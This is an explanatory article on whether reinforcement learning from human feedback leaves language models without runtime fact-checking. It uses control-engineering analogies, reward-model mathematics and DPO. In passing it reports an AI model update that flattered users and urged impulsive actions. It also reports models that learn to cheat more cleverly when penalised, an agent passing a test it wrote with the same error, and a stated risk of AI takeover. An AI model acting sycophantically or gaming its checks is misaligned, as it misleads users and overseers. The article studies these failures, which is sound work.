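# Reinforcement learning from human feedback without a runtime check on outputs: the open-loop argument and the replies to it

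## Preference training and the parts of a control loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will pick, and the language model then trains to score well on those predictions. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, RLHF was the central step in the usual method for turning a raw text predictor into an assistant, but it is now one of several stages.

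Chatbots trained with RLHF still make false statements, often in the same confident tone as true ones. One explanation comes from control engineering, the field behind thermostats and cruise control. According to this explanation, RLHF is open-loop control because nothing checks an answer against the facts when the chatbot produces it. The two fields use the word "feedback" differently. In RLHF it means a person's judgment of an answer during training, whereas in control engineering it means a measurement of a result that is then used to adjust the action that produced it.

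### A policy that samples text

In *Lecture 1* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert starts by describing a language model as something that assigns probabilities to text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time.

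When asked when the Suez Canal opened, a model might write "The canal opened in" and then assign a probability of 0.8 to 1869, the correct year, and the rest to other years. If each year is a single token and the model samples from these probabilities, about one answer in five will give a wrong year in an otherwise identical sentence.

The probabilities come from the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts. After training ends, a user's question changes the text that the model works from but not the weights.

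In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, such a rule is called a policy. A policy is a function that takes a situation and returns a probability for each possible action. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, and in the usual RLHF set-up the action is the whole answer.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, as the foundation of the modern recipe. Its developers started with a base model trained only to predict text from the web and tuned it on roughly 10,000 instructions paired with good responses. They then used 33,000 prompts to gather comparisons and fit the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning.

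In each comparison, a labeller sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale with no middle option, to prevent ties, but then kept only which answer won. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), another textbook, explains that pairs are used because people score single answers inconsistently.

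The answer a labeller prefers may still be wrong. Lambert points out that it is often only better than the alternative, for example because it is clearer or less wrong. If two answers give 1859 and 1867 as the year the Suez Canal opened, both are wrong, but a labeller can still choose one, and the choice goes into the data like any other.

The reward model turns these choices into scores. It is usually a language model with an extra output layer that gives a single number r for a prompt and an answer together. The formula that links scores to choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. That model supposes that each answer has a hidden strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of an answer is e raised to the power r, a line of algebra gives

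P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of one point predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time, and a lead of three points 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a loss of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and training lowers the average loss. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer scores two points above the rejected one and 2.13 when it scores two points below, so most of the adjustment comes from pairs that the reward model ranks incorrectly.

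Lambert notes that only differences between scores matter in this formula, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. The same is true of adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt, since labellers compare answers within a prompt. The scale therefore has no fixed zero, and no score by itself means "true" or "false". A score is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

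In the last stage the language model, now the policy, writes answers to a set of prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm shifts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Each answer gets one score for its whole length, so a paragraph with nine true sentences and one false one receives a single number, with no mark against the false sentence. The stage as a whole maximises

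expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model),

where the starting model is the model as it stood before preference training.

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. To estimate it, developers sample answers from the policy, subtract the starting model's log probability for each answer from the policy's, and average the results. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows when the policy favors answers that the starting model rarely gave.

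A question with two possible answers, A and B, illustrates the effect of β. The starting model gives each answer a probability of one half, and the reward model scores A one point higher. If the policy moves to 90% A and 10% B, the expected reward rises by 0.4 and the divergence is 0.37. With β at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.04, far less than the gain. With β at 2, the penalty is 0.74, which is more than the gain. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the starting model, and an exact formula gives the policy that best balances reward against the penalty. Whether A is true matters to the calculation only to the extent that it affected the scores.

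Practice has changed since InstructGPT. Developers often repeat the stages in rounds, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes refreshing the reward model with new human comparisons of the updated model's answers. Other recipes use no new human judgements. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented recipe, "RLHF" means training against a reward model already released by someone else, and the stage comes last because a learned reward is easy to game. Some recipes also drop the KL penalty, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large models of 2026, as Lambert reports in *Lecture 10*. Much of these two models' training uses verifiable rewards, which come from a test or a proof checker rather than a model of human approval and are harder to over-exploit. People who argue about RLHF and truth still have the pipeline above in mind.

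### A heater on a timer and a heater on a thermostat

In open-loop control, the action does not depend on any measurement of the result. For example, a homeowner who wants the house at 20 degrees might work out that two hours of heating is enough on an ordinary winter morning, and set a timer. The heater then runs for two hours on mild and freezing mornings alike.

A thermostat controls a room's temperature in a closed loop. The desired temperature of 20 degrees is the setpoint, and the thermometer that measures the room's temperature is the sensor. A comparator subtracts the thermometer's reading from the setpoint, and the difference is the error signal. This signal drives the heater, which is the actuator, the part that acts on the room. Cold wind and open windows are disturbances, which push the temperature away from the setpoint. The thermostat does not need information about the wind,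 because it responds to the temperature whatever caused the change.

The timer works as intended on a morning that matches the owner's assumptions, and it has no thermometer to go wrong. *Feedback for physicists* (Bechhoefer, 2005) gives the usual advice, which is to use open-loop control for changes known in advance and closed-loop control for uncertainty, and normally to include both in a good design.

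Boyd's Stanford lecture notes, *Feedback control systems*, compare open-loop control with feedback using an electric heater under a metal plate. The plate is meant to reach 150°F in a room at 70°F, and each watt is expected to warm it by one degree, so the open-loop controller supplies 80 watts. If the room is actually at 65°F, the plate ends up 5 degrees too cold. If each watt warms it by only 0.9 of a degree, it ends up 8 degrees too cold. Boyd then adds a sensor and a rule that changes the power by 10 watts for every degree of error. This reduces the 5-degree error to 0.45 of a degree and the 8-degree error to a degree or less.

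The general result needs only a few symbols. Let y be the deviation from the setpoint once everything has settled, and let d be the deviation that the disturbance would cause by itself. In an open loop nothing pushes back, so y = d. In a closed loop the sensor reports y + b, where b is its bias, and the controller and actuator together push back with L times the reported deviation. The number L is the loop gain. So

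y = d − L(y + b), which rearranges to y = (d − Lb)/(1 + L).

If a disturbance would leave a room 10 degrees too warm, a climate system that can both heat and cool, with a gain of 99, reduces the error to 10/100 = 0.1 of a degree, provided its thermometer is accurate. If the thermometer reads 2 degrees high, the system still removes almost all of the disturbance, but it also lowers the temperature by almost the full 2 degrees of thermometer error, so the room ends up 1.88 degrees too cold ((10 − 198)/100 = −1.88).

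Raising the gain does not help with that. At L = 999 the deviation is −1.99, even closer to the full 2 degrees. This happens because, as Bechhoefer explains, the controller responds to a measurement error just as it would to a change in the setpoint, so a thermometer that reads 2 degrees high has the same effect as a dial set 2 degrees low. The fraction of the disturbance that gets through is 1/(1 + L) and the fraction of the bias that gets through is L/(1 + L), so the two always add up to one.

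Feedback still helps as long as the sensor's error is smaller than the error it corrects. In the example, the closed loop keeps the room closer to the setpoint than the open loop does unless the thermometer reads more than about 10.2 degrees high. With no disturbance, the open loop is exactly right, while the loop with the biased thermometer is off by 1.98 degrees.

### Factual error and harmful output

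"Deviation from the setpoint" is clear for a heater but needs explaining for a chatbot. One example is a factual error, a false statement that an answer presents as true. Many writers call this a hallucination. *COMPASS* (2025), which proposes a way to suppress such errors while the model is writing, uses the word for content that is fluent but factually incorrect.

Factual errors are counted here by statement, so one answer can contain several errors, or one error among many true statements. Each statement is judged against the facts on the day of the answer. A chatbot that names as mayor someone who left office last month has made an error, even if every document in its training data names the same person. "I don't know" is not an error, because it asserts nothing about the mayor. A false claim by a character in a story that the user asked for is not an error either.

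Harmful output is different from false output. A wrong year for the Suez Canal hurts hardly anyone, while instructions for making a nerve agent may contain no false statement. Some answers are both false and harmful, such as one that gives the wrong dose of a drug, which makes the two easy to confuse. RLHF itself combines them, because it uses one score for helpfulness, manners, safety and accuracy. *Rufus-Air* gives the aim of its RLHF stage as concise, helpful and harmless final responses. A model could improve in all three respects without making fewer factual errors, so evidence that RLHF reduces harm does not show that it makes output more accurate.

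### Fitting the loop to a chatbot

Engineers and AI researchers have described several control loops involving language models, and they assign the parts of the loop differently. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey, reports that recent reviews of RLHF treat human preference as a closed-loop supervisory signal. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models inside networked control systems, treats a hallucination as a disturbance, in the form of a corrupted measurement that the larger system accepts as good. *COMPASS* puts the loop inside the model, with a classifier as the sensor and a controller that turns parts of the network up or down as the model generates text.

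These descriptions can all be right, because each refers to a different controlled quantity. Some versions of RLHF even contain a loop that works like a thermostat. Lambert recounts in his lecture on the penalty that the first paper to apply RLHF to language models, in 2019, did not fix β. Its developers chose a target for the KL divergence, measured the actual divergence during training, and raised β when the measurement was too high or lowered β when it was too low, by at most 2% at a time. This loop has a setpoint, a sensor, an error signal and an actuator. It controls the policy's distance from the starting model, which has no fixed relation to the truth of any answer.

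Lambert's textbook also uses a thermostat, to introduce reinforcement learning in general. The thermostat's policy reads the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and then reads the new temperature. In standard RLHF, by contrast, the policy answers a prompt from a dataset, the reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends without the answer producing a new situation for the policy to react to.

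For factual error, the controlled quantity has to be the truth of the statements in one answer at the time it is given. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) makes a similar distinction between what a model inherits from past checking of its training text and live correction of a draft. It says live correction requires that evidence arrive, that the checking be independent enough, that someone or something trace the discrepancy to its source, and that the revision improve the answer. These conditions correspond fairly closely to the working parts of a thermostat.

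The analogy with a thermostat is awkward in one respect. A thermostat's setpoint is known and the room temperature has to be measured, whereas a chatbot's answer is known and the unknown is the setpoint, which depends on the facts. Whatever acts as the sensor therefore has to find out about the world. The algebra still applies, because an error in the setpoint has the same effect on the error signal as an error in the reading, so a misleading source is equivalent to a biased thermometer. But truth has no unit of measurement and no one can measure a chatbot's loop gain, so the formula gives only qualitative predictions about when errors should grow or shrink.

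The table shows the mapping for one question, who the mayor of a certain town is. Evidence could count against this proposed mapping in at least two ways. It could show that the model's own processing acts as the comparator without any outside evidence, or that errors do not increase with the listed disturbances.

| Part of the loop | Room with a thermostat | Chatbot asked who the mayor is |
|---|---|---|
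| Setpoint | 20 degrees | Agreement with the facts: the person in office today |
| Disturbance | Cold wind, an open window | An election since training ended, or a town that the training text barely mentions |
| Sensor | Thermometer | A source of current evidence, such as a search of the town's website |
| Comparator | Subtracts the reading from the setpoint | A runtime check that sets the name in the draft beside the name in the evidence |
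| Error signal | The gap in degrees | A mismatch between the two names |
| Actuator | Heater | Whatever rewrites the draft or withholds it |

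## The argument that comparison stops when training ends

The claim that RLHF is open-loop control rests on a short argument:

1. To correct a new factual error, something has to compare the answer with evidence at the time of the answer.
2. RLHF makes its comparisons during training.
3. A deployed model running alone, with no search engine, tools or reviewer, makes no comparison with evidence.
4. Such a model can therefore avoid errors that its training covered, but it cannot correct new ones.

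The claim about the deployed model follows from how it produces text. The model computes P(answer | x, θ), where θ is its weights and x is the text it is working from. The state of the world, w, does not appear in this expression. The world influenced θ until training ended, and now it can influence the answer only if someone puts fresh evidence into the prompt. If a model gives the mayor's name a probability of 0.95 and the mayor loses an election tomorrow, the probability will still be 0.95 the day after, and the model's usual answer will be wrong.

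Some corrections may not need outside evidence, because some errors are visible in the text itself, such as an incorrect sum or a death date earlier than the birth date. A model might fix these by rereading its own draft. The argument is stronger for facts that neither the prompt nor the draft contains.

The conclusion is about correction, and a model can be accurate without correcting anything. A model that learned that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 needs no new evidence to give the right date. The argument also applies beyond RLHF, because training a model to predict web text, imitate good answers or earn verifiable rewards also stops before deployment. The common complaint that human approval is a poor guide to truth is separate, since it would still apply if labellers scored every answer as the chatbot gave it.

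### Inherited and live correction

Brett Reynolds, of Humber Polytechnic and the University of Toronto, develops the argument in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, published in August 2026. He assesses whole arrangements, meaning a model and any prompts, records, tools, checkers and reviewers active for a given task. He calls an output answerable to a fact if a mismatch between the two can affect what the arrangement produces, accepts or withdraws.

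One of his examples is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". If the number comes from a calibrated laboratory instrument, someone can detect a wrong value from the instrument's logs or a check against a known standard. A chatbot without tools may write the same sentence because laboratory reports usually contain numbers like that. The sentence is true under the same conditions in both cases, but the lead in the sample cannot affect the chatbot's number.

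Reynolds calls the effect of past corrections derivative answerability. Scientists recalibrated their instruments, teachers corrected explanations, and the text they left behind reflects those corrections. A model trained on the text inherits some of the benefit. Live answerability requires a way for a mismatch that arises now to affect the answer the model is writing. More or better training text can increase derivative answerability but cannot create live answerability.

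A model can inherit a correction towards the facts only if the people who made the original corrections were trying to get the facts right. A large body of propaganda also affects a model trained on it, but its writers revised it to persuade people or to follow a party line. The same condition applies to RLHF. When a labeller chooses between two answers about when the canal opened, the trained model inherits a correction towards the fact if she looked up the date first, but towards what sounded better to her if she chose on that basis.

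A model can still inherit a lot from training. Reynolds's test case is Othello-GPT, a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, the model's output changed. In Othello, however, the moves so far completely determine the position, so the input already contained everything the model needed. Predicting an election is different, because a list of past mayors does not determine who wins next.

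### Five conditions for correcting a new error

Even a live route may fail to correct anything. Reynolds describes a thermometer whose monitor checks it against a separate standard and raises an alert when it drifts. If everyone ignores the alerts, the readings stay wrong. An arrangement has what he calls corrective control only if it meets five conditions, each at least minimally, along one connected path.

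The table applies these conditions to two cases. In the first, a user asks a chatbot with no tools to name a mayor who took office last week. In the second, a coding agent, which is a language model that can write and run programs, writes a function that returns the number of days in a month.

| Condition | Chatbot with no tools | Coding agent that runs tests |
|---|---|---|
| Target access: the relevant fact reaches the arrangement | No. The election result is in neither the weights nor the prompt | Yes. Running the function shows that it gives February 2024 only 28 days |
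| Detectability: the arrangement can register a mismatch against some standard | No. It has no current record to set beside the name | Yes. The test expects 29 |
| Independence: the check does not simply repeat the original error | No. Asking the model again draws on the same weights | Depends on where the test came from |
| Attribution: the mismatch is specific enough to guide a response | No. Nothing has registered a mismatch | Yes. The failure report gives the input, the expected value and the actual value |
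| Effective uptake: the arrangement can make an improvement in time | Partly. It can rewrite the name, but nothing prompts it to | Yes. It edits the function and runs the tests again |

It can be hard to judge whether a test is independent. Suppose the agent repairs its function so that February has 29 days in every year divisible by four. The function is now right for 2024 but wrong for 1900, which was not a leap year. A test that a programmer copied from a 1900 calendar would expose the error. If the agent wrote the test from the same mistaken rule, the test would require 29 days in February 1900, and the faulty function would pass.

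Reynolds proposes measuring a checker's independence by error overlap, or how often the checker repeats the generator's error when the generator is wrong. He would also report how often the checker interferes with correct output. Using a different model as the checker does not guarantee a low overlap, and a model might check its own work fairly well if it first receives evidence from an independent source. His example from practice is Anthropic's coding agent, which passes each proposed action to a separate classifier that can block destructive or irreversible ones. Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the code and its history, but Reynolds notes that no measurement showed whether this made the classifier's errors less like the agent's.

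These conditions concern what an arrangement can do, so the number of corrections it makes is a poor measure of whether it meets them. A very accurate system may seldom need correcting, and a mediocre test suite can fail many times a day because the programmer makes many mistakes.

The agent's control over its calendar function does not extend to other subjects. If a user asks it who the mayor is and it has no search tool, it is in the same position as the chatbot. Tests that ran only during training do not help either. When developers reward a model for code that passes tests, all five conditions can hold while that training continues. Afterwards the model keeps whatever habits the tests produced, but its new code goes untested unless the deployed system runs tests. Reynolds similarly argues that a model that learned arithmetic against a checker still cannot tell a user whether today's figure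 is right.

### Related arguments from control, neuroscience and planning

Karnik and Bansal (2025) make a similar argument about harmful text in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*. They write that RLHF guarantees alignment only during training and provides no safeguards when the model is in use. "Guarantees" is too strong even for training, since RLHF raises the average score without ensuring that any particular answer is good.

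Their remedy is a loop that runs while the model generates text. A classifier for offensive language, trained on about 58 million tweets, scores the text. After each token, a second network uses the model's internal state to predict how bad the rest of the answer will get. If the prediction crosses a threshold, a filter searches for a small change to the internal state that improves the prediction. On a standard set of safety prompts, the monitor identified unsafe answers more accurately than two earlier methods that also treat the model as a dynamical system.

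This loop can check whether an answer is offensive without access to the outside world, because that depends mostly on the words in the answer. But whether an answer names the right mayor depends on who holds the office. With the same prompt and weights, the internal states behind the name would be identical the day before an election and the day after, so a monitor that reads only those states could not detect a change of mayor.

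*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) draws on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and reduces prediction errors by revising its model of the world or acting on the world. Under this theory, ordinary perception is a kind of hallucination that error signals keep in line with reality. *Predictive Minds* argues that language models lack a tight feedback loop of this kind. Their outputs affect the world, since people publish them and act on them, but the effects mostly do not return to the model, and developers train a new generation only about once a year. In a podcast interview with Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit contrasted this with moving his hand, which immediately changes what he sees.

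Closing the loop described in *Predictive Minds* would not always correct a model's errors, because the loop is not a fact check. One way Kulveit and colleagues expect it to close is through one model's text entering the next model's training data. If a chatbot names the wrong mayor and enough websites repeat the name, its successor will learn the error as if it were evidence. The successor's predictions will match the web better, but it will still name the wrong mayor. Kulveit and colleagues also count web search and RLHF itself as minimal ways of closing the loop, though they say that neither feeds the results of deployed use back into later training.

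In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) proposes choosing outputs by optimisation at the time of use. He wants systems that are safe by design rather than by fine-tuning. His system would estimate the state of the world, predict the results of possible actions with a learned world model, and pick the sequence of actions that minimises a cost function. One part of the function measures distance from the goal, and fixed guardrail terms penalise unsafe states along the way. He argues against current models partly with a formula for how errors compound as an answer gets longer.

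*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses existing systems that generate many candidate answers and use a separate network to pick the best, which LeCun calls a very primitive form of search. He also argues that fine-tuning cannot cover every question, because there are infinitely many and a long tail will always lie outside the training set. This limit supports the open-loop argument's claim that training protects only against the errors it covered.

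Optimising at the time of use does not in itself provide feedback. LeCun describes his design as identical to model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, takes the first step, measures the result and plans again. The repeated measurement closes the loop. A system needs current evidence as well as an objective, because one that optimised its answer about the mayor against a two-year-old world model would name whoever was mayor two years ago.

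Some of the limits in LeCun's 2024 slides are out of date. The slides list mathematics among the things language models do badly, but BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports a surge of mathematical advances by AI in October 2026. That progress is not evidence against the open-loop argument, because a proof checker can find a mistake in a proof without any information about current events.

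### Retraining and rollback as a slower loop

Developers monitor their models after release and change them in response to what they find. Defenders of RLHF can therefore reply that the loop is closed, only more slowly. A good test of this reply is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline of the rollout, which began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Staff monitored early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday they knew something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took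 about 24 hours.

This was a closed loop. The setpoint was OpenAI's written specification of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. The sensors were usage data and user feedback, staff compared the model's behavior with the specification, and the actuators were the system prompt and the choice of model version. The first correction came about three days after the rollout began, and the whole process took about five days.

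The loop controlled the model's general behaviour but did not correct answers users had already received. A loop that takes days can remove a tendency that lasts for weeks, but it is too slow to catch a false statement in a ten-minute conversation. Going back to an older version is also a poor way to fix outdated facts. The withdrawn update included fresher data, so the rollback may have left the model's knowledge slightly more out of date.

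The sensors had problems too. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the launch, the automated evaluations looked good and a small trial suggested users liked the new model, but none of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. Users' approval had helped to cause the problem and was then part of the evidence that the model was working well.

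Evaluations of factual errors had even less influence on what OpenAI did. The company wrote that it had used its hallucination evaluations more to track overall progress than to block a launch, and it promised to treat hallucination as a possible reason to block launches in future.

*When control meets large language models* describes RLHF as a control loop, with the model as the system under control, human feedback as the signal and reinforcement learning as the controller. This is a reasonable account of training, and it is compatible with the open-loop argument because the controller has stopped running by the time a user asks a question.

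### Feedback without an explicit comparator

Steven Byrnes, who writes about the brain and AI safety, objects to the idea that all feedback control has a setpoint, a comparator and an error signal. He is criticising a theory of the brain, but his objection applies equally to mapping a thermostat onto a chatbot.

Byrnes gives the example of a group of neurons involved in hunger. A hormone from an empty stomach excites them, while a hormone from a full gut and another from fat cells inhibit them. The neurons affect hunger, tolerance of pain and how much energy the body uses to keep warm. Byrnes says this is certainly feedback control, but that it has a setpoint and a comparator only in a loose sense. He points to research on "settling points", an alternative to fixed setpoints. A lake's level, for example, stays roughly constant because more water flows out when it rises, although nothing stores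 a target level.

The open-loop argument depends on whether a change in the controlled quantity can affect the output, not on whether the model contains a comparator. If feedback can work without a distinct comparator, failing to find one inside a language model would prove little, because the model might compare things in some diffuse way that no block diagram would show. When a person stops eating, the signals to the hunger neurons change, whether or not any part of the brain counts as a comparator. But a chatbot's parameters θ and input x stay the same when a town replaces its mayor, so its internal processes, however diffuse, have no change to respond to.

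The objection is stronger for errors that show up in the text. The model works from its own draft as it writes, which creates a loop that might correct a contradiction or a slip in arithmetic. The loop might also make things worse because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, the model's output becomes part of its input with nothing to distinguish the two. They compare this to a person who cannot tell their own actions from outside influences.

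### Corrections from users

Users can supply the missing evidence. If a chatbot names the old mayor and the user replies that she lost last week's election, the user has changed x, and the model can give the right name from then on. Reynolds accepts that this is corrective control, with the user as part of the arrangement, but only for that conversation. Later conversations, including other users', start without the correction. A memory feature can carry it into the same user's later conversations if the system loads the stored note and uses it.

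This kind of correction relies on a user who already knows the right answer or looks it up. People usually ask who the mayor is because they do not know. Suppose a user checks one claim in ten and corrects nine out of ten errors in those claims. If errors are equally common in the claims she does not check, she corrects 9% of all the errors.

Users also make mistakes, and a model that gives way to every objection will abandon true answers as readily as false ones, so Reynolds counts harmful changes as well as repairs. Memory can also carry the harm into later conversations. In its review of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI found that user memory sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy.

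### RLHF as one layer among several

Some defenders of RLHF reply that nobody proposed to rely on it alone. The record of Paul Christiano, one of its inventors, supports them. In 2023 he defended his early work on RLHF as a basic solution that researchers needed before they could make progress on harder problems. He had expected simple versions to run into difficulties, partly because people have trouble evaluating the consequences of a model's actions. He wanted later methods to give evaluators better tools, including help from other AI systems. The problems he listed for future work included how to train models to give more correct answers when human overseers cannot easily judge the results.

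If RLHF was always meant to be one layer among several, the open-loop argument is not a criticism of the people who developed it. But this reply does not refute the argument, which is about a model that runs without the other layers. Whether the argument applies to a particular product depends on what else is running. It may not apply to a chatbot that searches the town's website before it answers, but it does apply to the same model with its search tool switched off.

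More recently, Christiano said in a lecture that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursue goals of their own and people are powerless to stop them (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He put the risk at something like a coin flip if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can, but said that any such figure is a subjective opinion. He called the available fixes "promising but partial". According to the summary published with the lectures, current training produces models that pursue high scores, and penalising them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

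That failure comes from incomplete measurement, not a missing loop. When a penalty leads to cleverer cheating, someone has measured the model's behaviour and the measurement has changed the policy. But the measurement misses some of the cheating, so training favours the kinds that go undetected. A runtime check would have the same weakness if the model could produce false answers that the checker accepts.

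BetaKit reports that Christiano also predicts large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for humans to follow, so people will have to use AI to measure and review other AI. How much another layer of review helps would then depend largely on the independence condition, because a reviewer that shares the errors of the system it reviews will approve most of them.

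## What the trained model keeps of the reward model

Defenders of RLHF reply to the claim that comparison stops when training ends by arguing that training compiles the comparator into the model, much as a programmer compiles source code into a program that then runs without the source. The reward model scored many thousands of answers, the scores changed the weights, and the weights produce every later answer. The mathematics of RLHF supports much of this defence, because it links the reward exactly to the probabilities of an ideally trained policy.

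### The ideal policy

RLHF maximises the expected reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model. For one prompt, let s(a) be the probability that the starting model gives answer a, and let r(a) be the answer's reward. The best possible policy, t, is

t(a) = s(a) × e^(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of s(a) × e^(r(a)/β) over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one.

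*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r(a) = β log(t(a)/s(a)) + β log Z. If this expression replaces the reward in the objective for any policy p, the terms in s cancel, which leaves

expected reward − β × KL(p ‖ starting model) = β log Z − β × KL(p ‖ t).

The first term on the right does not depend on p. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when p equals t, so t is the unique best policy.

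In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as an application of Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how strongly the evidence favours it, then rescales the results. Here the starting model is the prior, e^(r/β) is the evidence and the trained policy is the updated belief. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight.

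On this reading, the penalty is there to keep some of the starting model's variety. Without it, the best policy would give the single highest-scoring answer every time, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse.

The evidence in this update is about what people prefer, so it favours the truth only as far as the labellers did.

### One question and two labellers

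Suppose someone asks who the mayor of a town is. The starting model gives the right name with probability 0.3, confidently gives a wrong name with probability 0.5, and says "I don't know" with probability 0.2. The table shows the ideal policy at β = 0.5 under two reward models, one fitted to a labeller who likes confidence and the other to a labeller who knows the answer.

| Answer | Starting model | Reward, labeller who likes confidence | Trained policy | Reward, labeller who knows the answer | Trained policy |
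|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right name | 0.3 | 1 | 0.18 | 1.5 | 0.85 |
| Wrong name, stated confidently | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.07 |
| "I don't know" | 0.2 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

For the first labeller, the three products s(a) × e^(r(a)/β) are 0.3 × e² = 2.22, 0.5 × e³ = 10.04 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. They add up to 12.46, and dividing each by that total gives 0.18, 0.81 and 0.02 after rounding.

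The first labeller only mildly prefers confidence. With a lead of half a point, the labeller chooses the wrong name over the right one in 62% of comparisons, or at odds of about 1.65 to 1. Training raises those odds to the power 1/β and multiplies the starting odds by the result. Here 1/β is 2, so the multiplier is 2.7. With β at 0.1, it would be 148. A slight preference among labellers can therefore become a near-certainty in the policy.

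Now suppose the wrong name belonged to a challenger who wins the next election. Neither model's output probabilities change. The model trained on the informed labeller's choices still names the old mayor 85% of the time, so its rate of factual error rises from 7% to 85%. The other model's error rate falls from 81% to 18%.

If the informed labeller compared the answers again after the election, the rewards for the two names would swap. Training the same starting model on the new rewards would give the new mayor a probability of 0.92. Current facts can enter the formula only through r, which stops changing when the labelling stops.

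Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways the procedure can fail. Developers can choose a bad target, or training can fall short of a good one. The election causes a different problem by making the target out of date. The target was good on the day of training, and the model matches it exactly.

Real training only approximates the ideal policy, because Z has a term for every possible answer, far too many to add up. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little practical difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a chosen distance. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account does not yet explain why expected reward rose roughly with the square root of the divergence in early RLHF experiments. The formula is a better guide to the direction training pushes a model than to the model's exact final probabilities.

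### The implicit reward

Anyone with both models can use the logarithmic form of the formula to work backwards from the probabilities to the reward. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also uses this form. In the informed labeller's case, β log(t(a)/s(a)) is 0.52 for the right name, −0.98 for the wrong one and −0.48 for "I don't know". Adding β log Z, which is 0.98, to each value gives the original rewards of 1.5, 0 and 0.5. The differences between the values are correct even without that constant, and a preference score depends only on differences.

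Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to the usual RLHF pipeline, relies on this relation. It has no separate reward model. Instead it treats β log(p(a)/s(a)) as the reward of an answer, where p is the policy in training. This is the implicit reward. DPO puts it into the Bradley-Terry formula for each human comparison, and β log Z cancels because both answers belong to the same prompt. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, give the resulting loss, which for one comparison is

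−log sigmoid(β log(p(chosen)/s(chosen)) − β log(p(rejected)/s(rejected))).

DPO training lowers the loss by raising the probability of the chosen answer, relative to the starting model, above that of the rejected one. With perfect optimisation, DPO would produce the same policy as fitting a reward model and then training against it.

The defence is therefore right that the weights can hold the comparator's score, but this does not show that the model uses the score to check its outputs. A homeowner could record when a thermostat turns the heater on over a winter, then program a timer with the average times. The timer would keep much of the thermostat's behaviour, but it would not respond when an open window cools the room.

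The well-trained model names the wrong person in only 7% of cases because that name has a low implicit reward, but when it does, nothing stops the answer from reaching the user. To check for this, the software would have to compute the implicit reward of the finished answer, compare it with that of the alternatives, and generate another answer if it was low. It would also need the starting model, because the implicit reward is a ratio of the two models' probabilities, and a deployed chatbot normally runs only the trained one.

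Developers can run both models. Zhu and colleagues describe a method that mixes the two models' outputs at every token, using a weight λ, with roughly the same effect as dividing β by λ after training. In the mayor example, setting λ to 2 would raise the informed labeller's 0.85 to 0.98 and the other labeller's 0.81 to 0.92, so the method strengthens whatever preference is in the weights. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a chatbot's answers, this setting raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 20% under ordinary DPO to 29%. It cut the score of a 3-billion-parameter version from 11% to under 5%, although the smaller model improved on another benchmark.

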